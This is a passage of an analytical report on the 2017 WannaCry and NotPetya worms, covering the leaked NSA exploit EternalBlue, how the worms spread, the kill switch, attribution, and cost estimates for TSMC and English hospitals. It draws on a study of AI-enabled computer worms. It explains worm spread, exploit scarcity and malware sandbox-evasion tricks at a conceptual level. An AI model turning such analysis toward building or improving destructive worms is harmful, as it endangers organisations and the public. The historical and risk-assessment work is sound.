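# WannaCry, NotPetya and other cyber events that caused mass economic harm through software alone

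## Worms, exploits and the 2017 leak

In May and June 2017 two computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread worldwide using the same flaw in Microsoft Windows. The first, WannaCry, began on Friday 12 May. It encrypted files, demanded money for their return and infected computers in at least 150 countries over a weekend (Fortune, 2017). American prosecutors later blamed a North Korean hacking team (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*). NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its main target was Ukraine, but it also hit the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the courier FedEx. Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)* puts the worldwide loss above $10 billion and records that Ukraine, the United States and Britain attributed the attack to Russia, which denied it.

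WannaCry and NotPetya used no weapon other than software, so they help test whether software alone can do catastrophic damage or whether an attacker must combine it with other means. A *single-domain event* is one in which the attacker's means all come from one field, here software, whatever fields the harm reaches. If a hospital cancels operations because an attack has locked its computers, that is a single-domain event, even though the harm is medical. A *cross-domain attack* needs means from several fields, such as hacking, biology, logistics, deception and physical force.

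The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm to damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the research group GovAI, collects estimates of $3 million to $20 million for the malware and its exploits. The whole operation cost $1 billion to $2 billion because it also required human spies and a set of mock centrifuges to test the code on, so the software made up at most about 2 percent of the total. Halstead and Righetti think that espionage and attacks on infrastructure generally need this wider range of skills, but that a worm like WannaCry does not. Whether such a worm could count as catastrophic depends partly on the threshold, which is $1 billion of damage in California law and more than $100 billion for OpenAI.

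### The parts of a worm

In early 2017, Windows contained a mistake in the part that lets computers share files over a network. A flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use is called a *vulnerability*. An office full of Windows computers could have run with this one indefinitely as long as no attacker used it.

An *exploit* is code that uses a vulnerability to take control of a computer or disrupt it. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it take different skills. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the exploit, code-named EternalBlue, for the Windows file-sharing flaw. An intruder could have used EternalBlue to enter one office computer and stopped there, roughly as a spy would.

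WannaCry was a *worm*, malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another without the attacker breaking into each one. The first infected machine in an office scans for others with the same flaw, and each of those does the same. A worm's *payload* is the part that does the intended harm. WannaCry's payload encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but its victims had no working way to get their data back. This makes it a *wiper*, malicious software that destroys data, even if it is disguised as something else. Many worms have had no such payload and did their damage by clogging networks or using infected machines to send spam. WannaCry and NotPetya were *data-damaging worms*, a narrower class that encrypts, erases or corrupts data on a large number of machines.

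A *patch* is a software update that removes a vulnerability. It protects a machine only once somebody installs it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch for it can exist. The Windows flaw was a zero-day for years, but Microsoft had learned of it before either worm appeared.

### Spread with and without a click

Many worms of the early 2000s spread by email. When a recipient opened the attachment containing the worm, it mailed itself to everyone in that person's address book. Each new infection required someone to read the email and make the mistake of opening the attachment.

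As a hypothetical example, suppose every infected computer emails the worm to 50 people and one in 25 of them opens it. Each infection then leads to two more, so the outbreak doubles, but only once per round of email-reading, which may take until the next morning. If news warnings persuade half of the people who would have opened the attachment to leave it alone, each infection leads to only one more and the outbreak stops growing.

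WannaCry spread without any action by a user, so warning users could not help. An infected machine searched its local network and random internet addresses for other computers with the flaw and took over those it found. The worm's speed depended on how quickly infected machines could search, and the number of unpatched machines they could reach limited its spread. Defenders had to install the patch or take computers off the network before the worm found them.

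Halstead and Righetti use the term *elite exploit* for code that makes this kind of spread possible. Such an exploit needs no action by the victim, gives high-level control of the machine and works on more than ten million systems. EternalBlue met all three criteria. It gave the highest level of control that Windows has, and some 400 million computers were vulnerable before the patch. A damaging worm may not need an elite exploit, though. Email worms infected millions of machines before mail filtering improved, and reviewers of the GovAI study suggested other routes, such as a worm that infects visitors to popular websites or one that combines many weaker exploits. Halstead and Righetti leave open whether such worms could do comparable harm.

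### How EternalBlue got out

NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the Windows flaw and writing code to exploit it, according to press reports that Halstead and Righetti cite. The agency had EternalBlue by 2012 and used it for surveillance and counterterrorism for at least five years. A spy agency needs to keep such a tool secret because it starts to become less useful once Microsoft learns of the flaw.

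Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) relays a Washington Post account in which the NSA staff who deployed EternalBlue marvelled at its power and at the havoc it could cause if it got loose. Some officials discussed whether to tell Microsoft. The US government had a formal procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which weighs a flaw's intelligence value against the risk of leaving everyone exposed to it. In *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier reasons that the NSA must have found this flaw after the process began in 2010, and he faults any process that lets such a dangerous flaw stay unpatched for years. He concedes that outsiders know little about how the process works, or even whether every flaw goes through it.

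One argument for the NSA's secrecy is that it does the public little harm if nobody else knows of the flaw. Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools Released by the Shadow*, gives some support to the premise that nobody else knew. Microsoft patched four of five serious Windows zero-days the NSA held, including EternalBlue's, only after the agency reported them, and he concludes that nobody else had discovered those four. A commenter on his site objected that the record shows only that nobody else had announced them. Either way, the argument assumed that the NSA could keep its tools secret, but they leaked in 2017.

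Before 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue and many other NSA tools. The group tried to sell them but did not get the price it wanted, as the security company mnemonic notes in an advisory. On 8 January 2017 it put up for auction a set of files that, according to emptywheel's *In Media Res* (2018), the NSA knew included the Windows file-sharing exploit.

The NSA warned Microsoft around January, according to The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017). Microsoft then quietly delayed its February updates, so the March round contained what Trend Micro called essentially two months' worth. That round included the fix for EternalBlue, released on 14 March 2017 in security bulletin MS17-010. The public had little reason to treat it as more urgent than the other fixes, because the NSA officials who had alerted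 Microsoft did not tell outsiders how severe the flaw was, as Goodin recounts in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*.

One month later, on 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download. CISA's alert *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) confirms the date. Experts at first thought the tools were zero-days, which exploit flaws that have no patch, and Fortune (2017) that day described the release as an emergency for Microsoft. By that night Microsoft had checked the list of exploits. Its *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) shows that the March bulletin addressed EternalBlue and three related exploits, and that older updates addressed most of the rest. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) guessed from the timing that somebody had tipped Microsoft off, which the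 Washington Post confirmed a month later.

After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments that hoard software flaws and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison leaves out some of Microsoft's own responsibility. The Register found that the company had built a fix in February for Windows XP, an old version it no longer supported, but released it to the public only after WannaCry had started spreading.

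WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's bulletin announced the patch and 28 days after the leak. NotPetya struck 105 days after the bulletin and 74 days after the leak. Halstead and Righetti write that the patch was available one to two months before the attacks, which is right for WannaCry but too short for NotPetya, as their own timeline shows. An organisation that lost machines to EternalBlue in late June had had fifteen weeks to install the update, including six after WannaCry made the danger front-page news.

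### The leak as a natural experiment

Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition and leaves the others roughly the same, so that observers can see that condition's effect. Before the leak, only the NSA and whoever had taken its tools had EternalBlue. Afterwards, everyone could get it for free. The list of major worms that they take from the researcher Tom Johansmeyer has no entries between Conficker, in 2008, and WannaCry, which was followed by NotPetya less than seven weeks later. They infer that the exploit had been the hardest component to get, and that actors who had not launched such a worm before did so once the exploit was free.

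WannaCry's history is the best evidence for this. On 9 February 2017 security researchers found an early version that could not spread by itself. The version of 12 May could, so the ransomware came first and the leak gave it a way to spread. The FBI's account, as emptywheel summarises it, describes some of the steps. On 18 and 23 April the security company RiskSense published its own reworking of EternalBlue. From 23 April until the day of the attack, someone using an internet address that investigators had linked to Lazarus, the North Korean group, repeatedly visited the RiskSense site, and the worm used the RiskSense version. The free component therefore combined the NSA's work with changes made by defenders who were studying it.

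NotPetya fits the experiment less well. Sandworm, the Russian group behind it, had begun work in December 2016 and may have had the NSA exploits by February, in which case their publication in April gave it nothing new. Fortune reported that the Shadow Brokers were widely believed to have ties to the Russian government. If they did, the leak was hardly an outside shock to Russia. NotPetya also did not rely on leaked exploits alone, since it could steal passwords from an infected machine and use them to enter patched computers.

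It is also unclear what the leak changed. Perhaps Russia and North Korea had no elite exploits until the leak gave them one, or perhaps they had some but were saving them for espionage, since a worm reveals its exploit to defenders everywhere. EternalBlue was already public and patched, so using it in a worm gave away no secret. Halstead and Righetti do not choose between these explanations, though they think Russia could probably build such exploits and North Korea is less likely to be able to. Under either explanation, elite exploits were scarce even for states. But if the second is right, the leak made the two states more willing to release a worm rather than more able to, and a state can have the means for a worm for years without using it.

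Halstead and Righetti describe the exploit as the bottleneck, but they say that the timeline supports this view only weakly and that it is unclear how much harder the exploit was than everything else. The payload was cheap, since comparable ransomware and wipers now sell for around $1,000. Halstead and Righetti can only estimate the labour from assumptions. One, three or five people working on EternalBlue for a year would make 12, 36 or 60 person-months, and their corresponding figures for the rest of WannaCry are 3, 12 and 25. The middle figures differ by a factor of three and the ranges overlap, so the gap is smaller than "bottleneck" suggests, although a month of an NSA specialist's time is not equivalent to a month of an ordinary programmer's.

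Respondents to the GovAI survey put the number of hobbyist hackers at about a million and of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, and Halstead and Righetti think it very likely that some of them would release a destructive worm if they could. All of them had access to EternalBlue from 14 April. None produced anything as damaging as WannaCry in the few months before most machines had the patch, which is also evidence of how hard the work remaining after the leak was. The closest was EternalRocks, a worm by an unknown creator that appeared about a month after the leak. It used seven of the NSA tools where WannaCry used two, but it carried no destructive payload, and its creator shut it down within weeks when the press noticed it. EternalRocks suggests that more than the two states could do the remaining work, although nobody knows how many people built it or how skilled they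 were. The work was still not trivial, since North Korea's hackers had the hardest part in hand and spent at least three months on development, yet released a worm with numerous errors in its code that a single researcher halted within hours.

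## WannaCry: how it spread and how it was stopped

### Friday 12 May

WannaCry started to spread at about 8 a.m. UTC (9 a.m. in Britain). Each copy of the worm tried to contact the same web domain when it began running, and MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) dates the outbreak from when those requests first appeared in internet records. MalwareTech is the pen name of Marcus Hutchins, then a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic. At about 10 a.m. he checked a British platform where organisations share reports of attacks and saw a few ransomware cases, which was not unusual. By 2:30 p.m. the platform was full of posts about health-service computers all over the country.

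Early accounts differ on how the first machines were infected. Recorded Future's *WannaCry Ransomware Analysis* relays an FBI alert that attributed the infections to deceptive emails or compromised remote-desktop connections. Hutchins doubted the email theory because he did not believe so many health workers had opened the same malicious attachment on one day. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) identifies the Windows file-sharing flaw as the main and perhaps the only route. Emails could still have infected a few machines at the start, but the file-sharing flaw is enough to explain the rest.

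After failing to reach its domain, the worm installed itself as a Windows service so that it would start again whenever the computer did. It then encrypted files and searched for new victims on the local network and at random internet addresses. On each machine it found, it first checked for DoublePulsar, a backdoor created by another leaked NSA tool. If there was no backdoor, it tried EternalBlue. It stopped trying an address after five failed attempts, and it stopped searching after 24 hours unless somebody restarted the computer.

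Five attempts were sometimes not enough to infect a machine, because EternalBlue overflows an area of memory whose layout varies, so the same attack can succeed on one try and fail on the next. When Kryptos Logic released the worm on test machines, it infected Windows 7 only after several tries. Of two versions of Windows XP, one was unaffected and the other crashed at random without becoming infected. The encyclopedia article *WannaCry ransomware attack* cites a Kaspersky Lab study in which 98 percent of affected computers ran Windows 7 and fewer than 0.1 percent ran XP. The Windows XP fix that Microsoft had held back until after the outbreak would therefore have prevented few infections, though it might have prevented some crashes.

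WannaCry encrypted each file with a separate key, then encrypted those keys with a second, much stronger one (Conti, Gangwal and Ruj, 2018, *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns*). Victims could recover their files without the attackers' help only in limited cases. An on-screen message demanded $300 in Bitcoin within three days or $600 after that, and threatened to delete the files after seven days.

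Halstead and Righetti cite a modelling study which estimates that infections doubled about every 1.2 hours before the worm was stopped. At that rate, an outbreak grows about 57-fold in seven hours, far too slowly to turn one infected computer into the 230,000 they count for the same period. Either the worm spread faster at first or it started from thousands of machines.

### The domain

Hutchins got a copy of the malware from a fellow researcher, ran it on an isolated machine and saw it try to contact a web domain with a long gibberish name. Nobody owned the domain, so he bought it at roughly 4 p.m. in Britain, about seven hours after the outbreak began. It cost $10.69, according to a Guardian report that BGR quotes.

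Hutchins bought the domain because he expected it to help him track the outbreak. Many malicious programs contact a domain to receive instructions, and a researcher who registers it first can count the infected machines and sometimes take control of them. Researchers call a server that collects this traffic a sinkhole. Hutchins had registered several thousand of these domains in the previous year.

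The domain turned out to control a *kill switch*, a check inside WannaCry that could stop it from running. Each copy of the worm tried to connect to the domain when it started, and exited if the connection succeeded. Otherwise, it went on to encrypt files and spread. Every connection failed until someone bought the domain, after which most of them succeeded.

It took Hutchins more than two hours to learn this. An analyst at Talos, Cisco's security group, asked him for his sample and could not get it to do anything. At 6:23 p.m. Hutchins asked an employee to check whether the worm would switch to other domains. Five minutes later the employee reported, wrongly, that buying the domain had set off the encryption. Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint had just posted the opposite on Twitter. Hutchins settled it by running the worm with the domain reachable and then with it blocked, and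 the worm encrypted his files only in the second test.

Newspapers called Hutchins an accidental hero. Kryptos Logic objected to "accidental" because he was doing his ordinary job. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, adds that registering unclaimed malware domains is so common that somebody was bound to register this one. If so, stopping WannaCry depended less on Hutchins than the story suggests, but infections were doubling in little more than an hour, so a delay until the evening would still have mattered a good deal.

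### After the switch

The domain did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it protected a newly infected machine only if that machine could reach it. Some companies' firewalls blocked the connection, and some internet providers may have blocked the domain because they thought it was part of the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped persuade others that the sinkhole did not belong to the criminals. The worm kept working on networks that could not reach the domain, so encryption continued worldwide, though at a much lower rate.

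The switch also depended on one company's servers staying up. Unknown attackers repeatedly flooded them with traffic, at first using Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that had earlier knocked large parts of the web offline. If the servers had failed, every new copy of WannaCry would have failed to reach the domain and started encrypting files again. Kryptos Logic kept the servers running through the first two days, and Amazon and Cloudflare later helped for free.

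Hutchins had warned that the attackers could delete the domain check and release the worm again. Altered versions appeared within days, but most kept the check and used a different domain. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that the company had registered one of the new domains, which was receiving about one connection per second, and credited the registration with saving thousands of victims. Kryptos Logic thought that such versions hardly spread. It guessed that somebody with basic skills had edited the original program and wanted researchers to find the new kill switch.

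The kill switch also left the Windows flaw open. The worm could still break into an unpatched computer, where it would check the domain and exit without the owner noticing. One organisation that had escaped infection in the first 72 hours had a single infection on 18 May. A week later its network had contacted the sinkhole nearly 150,000 times, from which Kryptos Logic inferred that at least 15,000 of the organisation's machines had been infected. Because no files were locked and no ransom was demanded, its managers may not have known about the infections.

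### Why the attackers included it

Perhaps WannaCry's creators wanted a way to stop the worm if it spread out of control. Hutchins at first favored a different explanation, that the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid study. Researchers often run malware in a *sandbox*, an isolated system that imitates a normal computer, and some sandboxes answer every web request, even one for a domain that does not exist. A program can test for this by contacting a nonexistent domain and shutting down if it gets a reply. An older program called Necurs tries five random domains and exits if they all lead to the same address. WannaCry used one fixed domain, so when Hutchins bought it, every infected machine that could reach it looked like a sandbox.

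Grooten finds neither explanation satisfactory, because WannaCry's creators must have known that a researcher would soon register the domain, and there were much better ways to stop the worm or detect a sandbox. After the FBI arrested Hutchins in August 2017 over unrelated banking malware, some people suggested that he had planted the kill switch himself to become famous. Grooten, who knows him, does not believe this.

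A later theory, that the worm was unfinished, avoids Grooten's objection. Halstead and Righetti report that Hutchins has since pointed to signs in the code that WannaCry escaped slightly earlier than its developers intended. If so, the domain may have been there to make testing easier. An early escape would also fit with the Lazarus-linked visits to the RiskSense site, which continued until the day of the attack, and with the serious fault in the payment system. Neither is strong evidence, because careless developers could have released a finished worm with the same defects.

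### Reach and victims

The usual figure of 230,000 infected machines covers only the first hours. Over the following two weeks, the sinkhole logged contacts from about 727,000 internet addresses that probably belonged to victims. This doesn't give the number of infected computers, because a large office may put thousands of machines behind one address, while a single machine may go through several in countries such as India, where providers often reassign them. Kryptos Logic estimates that the worm encrypted files on a few hundred thousand machines before the kill switch took effect, and that it entered another two to three million afterwards without doing harm. The company also claims to have averted 14 to 16 million infections, but this total counts repeat infections of the same computer.

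Ninety countries had more than 1,000 affected addresses each, so the often-quoted total of 150 countries probably includes many where WannaCry was only a minor nuisance. China had by far the most contacts per address. Kryptos Logic suggests three possible reasons but could not choose among them: pirated copies of Windows, file sharing left open to the internet, and a slow move to Windows 10.

English hospitals became the best-known victims. Outside health care, The Conversation's *How WannaCry caused global panic* lists the carmaker Renault, FedEx, Russia's interior ministry, and telecoms and gas companies in Spain. Among the worst affected was the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, where WannaCry infected 90 percent of systems, according to a trade magazine cited by Halstead and Righetti. Most of these organisations were large and had old internal networks, where one unpatched computer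 could expose many others.

### The ransom

The attackers made little money. Conti and colleagues traced the payments through Bitcoin's public ledger and counted a payment as ransom if it matched the sum demanded at that day's exchange rate. Up to early October 2017 they found 238 such payments, worth 47.17 bitcoins or about $86,000. Of these, 192 were for $300 and 46 were for the higher late demand of $600. The attackers' accounts received 341 payments in all, worth almost $100,000, but the rest did not match the sums demanded.

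If there were 230,000 victims, then about one in a thousand paid. PYMNTS's *Hacker Tracker* estimates that the attackers would have collected roughly $60 million if every victim had paid promptly. Dark Reading's *WannaCry* notes that a single American hospital had paid 40 bitcoins in an earlier, unrelated case, nearly as many as all of WannaCry's victims paid together.

The Conversation compares WannaCry with the older ransomware CryptoWall, which it says earned $325 million. That figure is probably too high. By the strict method of Conti and colleagues, CryptoWall's identifiable ransoms came to $2.2 million, and its accounts received $45 million in total. WannaCry earned about 4 percent of even the lowest of these figures.

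Few victims paid the $300 ransom, partly because large organisations often had backups or kept their data on a central server. There was also little point in paying. The attackers had meant to give each victim a separate Bitcoin address so that they could tell who had paid and unlock that victim's files. Because of a programming error that let two operations run in the wrong order, the worm instead showed everybody one of three fixed addresses, and the attackers had no way to match a payment to a computer.

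### Attribution to North Korea

A few days after the outbreak, the researcher Neel Mehta noticed that the February version of WannaCry shared a function with Contopee, a program associated with Lazarus. The function imitates the opening message of an encrypted web connection so that the malware's traffic looks ordinary. It fills the message with 12, 18, 24, 30 or 36 codes picked at random from a fixed table of 75. Kryptos Logic found this too specific to be library code, but thought an outsider could have studied the Lazarus version and rebuilt it.

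The FBI later argued against that possibility in a criminal complaint published by the U.S. Department of Justice. An agent explained that changing a few instructions in a finished program is easy, but adding a substantial function is hard. The agent added that an outsider who reconstructed the source code and recompiled it would produce a noticeably different program. Because the Lazarus source code was not public and the matching parts were too similar to have been reconstructed, the agent concluded that one group wrote all the programs or at least had direct access to the same code.

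This argument concerns an early sample, which could not spread by itself. In principle, somebody else could have taken it and added EternalBlue. The Lazarus-linked visits to the site with the reworked exploit connect the group to the version that did spread. emptywheel criticises the agent's affidavit for leaving out the Shadow Brokers' January auction of the NSA files and for saying little about who the Shadow Brokers were. Those gaps affect the history of the exploit more than the case against Lazarus.

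North Korea denied involvement, and its deputy ambassador to the United Nations called the accusation "ridiculous", according to a news report reproduced in ePanorama's *An NSA-derived ransomware worm is shutting down computers worldwide* (2017). In September 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who had worked for a North Korean front company linked to military intelligence. It accused him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carry maximum sentences of five and twenty years respectively. The Treasury imposed sanctions on him and the company. The complaint also covered the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) said that Park was believed to be in North Korea,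 out of reach of an American court, so the charges remained unproven.

WannaCry was a poor way for the attackers to make money, however much it cost everyone else. If the prosecutors are right, the same group stole nearly a thousand times as much from one bank as it earned from the worm.

### The outbreak at TSMC

Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* found that WannaCry was still affecting thousands of computers more than two years after the outbreak. The costliest known later infection hit Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a chipmaker that supplies Apple, on 3 August 2018, almost seventeen months after Microsoft released the patch.

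TSMC staff installed a new piece of factory equipment that already contained the malware and connected it to the company's network without scanning it first. Caixin Global's *Taiwan Chipmaker Back Online After Outbreak of Suspected North Korean Virus* (2018) reports that the worm spread to plants in Tainan, Hsinchu and Taichung. Production stopped for two days, according to SecurityWeek's *Chip Giant TSMC Says WannaCry Behind Production Halt*. The company had recovered about 80 percent of the affected tools by the afternoon of 5 August (TSMC, 2018) and recovered the rest the next day. The most advanced plants took longest. The Liberty Times reported that the chief executive, C.C. Wei, blamed a failure to follow procedure and denied rumours of sabotage or a targeted attack.

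The factory computers ran an unpatched Windows 7 and had no internet connection. Notebookcheck points out that this precaution also kept them from reaching the kill switch. That may explain why the worm spread so freely. But on a machine that could not reach the domain, the original WannaCry would also have encrypted files and shown a ransom demand, whereas TSMC reported no demand and no damage to its data. This variant may have had no working payload. If so, the worm's spread, or the work of removing it, was enough to stop some of the world's most advanced factories.

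TSMC first expected the outbreak to reduce its quarterly revenue by about 3 percent. The next day it lowered the estimate to less than 2 percent, according to DIGITIMES's *Virus incident to affect less than 2% of 3Q18 revenues* (2018), and it expected to make up the delayed shipments by the end of the year. TSMC's annual report puts the final loss at NT$2,596 million ($85 million), half the $170 million that Notebookcheck had mentioned as possible. Nobody appears to have aimed the outbreak at TSMC, but the company lost about a thousand times what all of WannaCry's victims had paid in ransom.

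### The total cost

Few organisations published a loss as exact as TSMC's. Halstead and Righetti found no systematic estimate of WannaCry's worldwide cost, so they made their own, $1 billion to $4 billion, using a different method for each end of the range.

The upper estimate is based on NotPetya. They put that worm's damage at about $10 billion and its infections at 664,000, and calculate damage of $17,000 per infection. Multiplying this by WannaCry's 230,000 infections gives about $4 billion. The rounded figures they print give $15,000 and $3.5 billion, so they presumably used a higher unrounded damage total. They call the $4 billion an upper bound because NotPetya made whole computers unusable, while WannaCry mainly encrypted data files, which victims could sometimes recover.

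This bound is uncertain, however. The number of NotPetya infections comes from one anonymous expert in Ukraine, who extrapolated from the cases he had seen. The WannaCry number covers only the first hours, and the true figure may be higher if Kryptos Logic is right that the worm disrupted "a few hundred thousand" machines. The cost per infection could also have differed for reasons other than the payload, such as which companies each worm reached.

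Halstead and Righetti base the lower end of their range on a published estimate that WannaCry cost English hospitals about £6 million. They scale this up to the whole health service and then to the world, and arrive at about $1 billion. They describe the assumptions as highly subjective and say they have little confidence in the answer. In a footnote, they show how much the result depends on the scaling by assuming instead that the world economy lost the same share of its output as the English health service lost of its budget. The global cost would then be $4.4 billion on the hospital estimate and $68 billion on a government estimate of £92 million, both above their range. These figures are almost certainly too high, because the health service was among the worst-hit organisations anywhere.

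Halstead and Righetti use different figures within the range. Their summary gives approximately $1 billion, and a later projection starts from $2 billion. The prosecutors' estimate of "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of dollars is no more precise and may include the group's other attacks.

News reports often put the cost at $4 billion, but Halstead and Righetti found no published calculation that supports this figure. The top of the GovAI range is also $4 billion, but they reach it only by assuming that each WannaCry infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, which they think is too high. The match therefore does not independently confirm the press figure. WannaCry probably reached the $1 billion threshold in California law, though only just at the low end of the range, and fell far short of OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

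## WannaCry in English hospitals

The lower end of the GovAI cost range is based on a figure for English hospitals, where WannaCry's effects are better documented than anywhere else. In 2017 England's National Health Service (NHS) had 236 trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances, or community and mental-health services, and about 7,500 general practitioner (GP), or family doctor, practices. Government auditors investigated the attack because the NHS is a public service. Hospitals also report their activity to a national database, which researchers could search afterwards.

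### What the auditors counted

The first trusts reported problems late on the morning of Friday 12 May. At 4 p.m. NHS England, which coordinates the health service, declared a major incident. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises government spending for Parliament, found in its *Investigation* (2018) that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 trusts. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them, including 25 acute trusts, which run general hospitals. The other 46 reported disruption but no infection. The worm also locked devices at 595 GP practices, about 8 percent of the total.

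These counts rely largely on self-reporting by organisations. Some of the 46 had a few infected machines that they did not report. Four trusts later disputed how the auditors had classified them, as the health service's chief information officer, William Smart, notes in *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018). Later papers sometimes blur the categories. For instance, *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* reports that WannaCry infected more than 80 hospitals.

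Many of the 46 trusts had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because central advice came too late on the Friday. Some disconnected from N3, the broadband network that linked all NHS sites, and others lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. Staff went back to pen and paper. The shutdowns were a reasonable precaution, but trusts without email could not receive instructions from national bodies, and staff shared information on WhatsApp instead. The Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally, and it took until 6:45 p.m. to settle that NHS England would lead the response.

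At infected trusts, staff could not open patient records, send test results to GPs or discharge patients normally. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the NHS total, and hospitals disconnected other devices to protect them. Smart notes that a working scanner was sometimes useless because the computer that displayed its images was locked.

Five acute trusts, in London, Essex, Hertfordshire, Hampshire and Cumbria, had to divert some emergency patients to other hospitals. The other 20 infected acute trusts kept treating emergencies through the weekend. Two hospitals were still diverting patients on Tuesday 16 May.

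WannaCry disrupted patients with planned appointments the most. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled first appointments between 12 and 18 May, but this excluded follow-ups and any cancellations that trusts identified after 18 May. It estimated a total of 19,494 by assuming that hospitals had cancelled follow-ups in proportion to their usual number, or about 1.8 for each cancelled first appointment. If hospitals tried to protect new patients, they would have cancelled relatively more follow-ups and the estimate would be too low. NHS England told the auditors that it did not plan to find out the actual number.

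The cancellations included at least 139 urgent appointments for people with suspected cancer, which Smart puts at about 0.4 percent of such referrals. Nobody recorded how many GP appointments were cancelled, how many patients and ambulances went to a different emergency department, or how many organisations received test results late.

In October 2016, seven months before WannaCry, a ransomware attack did more damage to a single trust, Northern Lincolnshire and Goole. It led to 2,800 cancelled appointments over four days, and high-risk women in labour had to move to other hospitals. WannaCry's estimated total averages about 240 cancellations per disrupted trust. It caused a national emergency because it reached so many trusts at once, although most of them lost only a small part of their work.

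### Why the worm got in

Every infected NHS organisation was running a version of Windows that was either unpatched or no longer supported. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March. Only about 5 percent of NHS devices still used Windows XP, which was unsupported. Smart writes that none of the 80 affected trusts had applied the patch, but the evidence he cites covers only the infected trusts.

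NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had told trusts in March and again in late April to install the patch. It could not force them to, and the Department had no formal way of checking whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had also carried out voluntary security inspections at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

Some machines, such as MRI scanners with Windows XP built in, were hard to patch because only the manufacturer could update them. NHS England and NHS Digital told the auditors that manufacturers' support was often poor. Trusts could still have protected these scanners by isolating them from the rest of the network, though staff would then have had to move images and results by hand.

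A trust could also have kept WannaCry out without patching, by using a firewall to block outside connections to the Windows file-sharing service, which the worm needed to reach. The auditors concluded that properly managed firewalls facing the internet would have protected organisations whether or not they had patched. Smart specifies firewalls facing N3, through which WannaCry also spread. A trust that blocked connections from the internet but accepted everything from N3 was still exposed to infected machines at other NHS sites.

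The auditors found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's management. Inspectors had rated 12 percent of the 34 infected trusts inadequate for leadership, compared with 7 percent of the others, but that 12 percent was only four trusts. Infection was more clearly linked to size, since 23 of the 34 had more staff than the median trust. Some large trusts had grown through mergers and were running many versions of Windows.

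Twenty-nine of the infected trusts were in the north, the Midlands or the east of England. NHS England believes this is because the worm reached them earlier in the day, before the kill switch took effect, and not because their security was worse. If so, luck partly determined which trusts WannaCry infected, which makes it more reasonable to measure the damage by comparing infected trusts with the rest.

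### What hospital records show

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital activity in the WannaCry week, the seven days from Friday 12 May 2017, with the rest of April to June, excluding the two weeks on either side of the attack. The data came from Hospital Episode Statistics, the national record of admissions, outpatient appointments and emergency visits.

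Activity across all trusts was not unusual in the week of WannaCry. Hospitals cancelled 175,552 outpatient appointments that week, compared with 164,408 the week before. The national total is always this large, so ten thousand extra cancellations can easily go unnoticed in it.

The effect appeared when Ghafur and colleagues compared the change at infected trusts with the change at the others, a method called difference-in-differences. They adjusted for the day of the week, public holidays and lasting differences between hospitals. Each infected trust admitted about 13 fewer patients a day than expected, or about 6 percent. Emergency admissions fell by 4 percent and planned admissions by 9 percent, nearly all of them day cases. Visits to emergency departments fell by 6 percent. Infected trusts also cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected over the week. That figure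 is lower than NHS England's 19,494, but it excludes the 46 trusts that reported disruption without infection.

The comparison is biased in both directions. If a patient went to an uninfected hospital instead, the method counts a loss at one trust and a gain at another, which exaggerates the gap between them. The comparison group also appears to include trusts that had shut down their own systems, which would make the gap look smaller. Hospitals with locked computers may also have treated patients without recording it.

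Ghafur and colleagues multiplied the lost activity by the standard prices the NHS pays, such as £1,970 for an emergency admission and £97.50 for an outpatient appointment. The total was £5.9 million, with a 95 percent confidence interval of £3.6 million to £8.2 million. Lost admissions accounted for £4 million of this, cancelled appointments for £1.3 million and missed emergency visits for £0.6 million.

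Ghafur and colleagues also calculated that the loss would have been £35 million if WannaCry had infected every trust equally badly. That assumes the effect at each trust would stay the same, but in 2017 the five trusts that turned emergency patients away had working hospitals nearby to take them. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without this spare capacity.

### £6 million or £92 million

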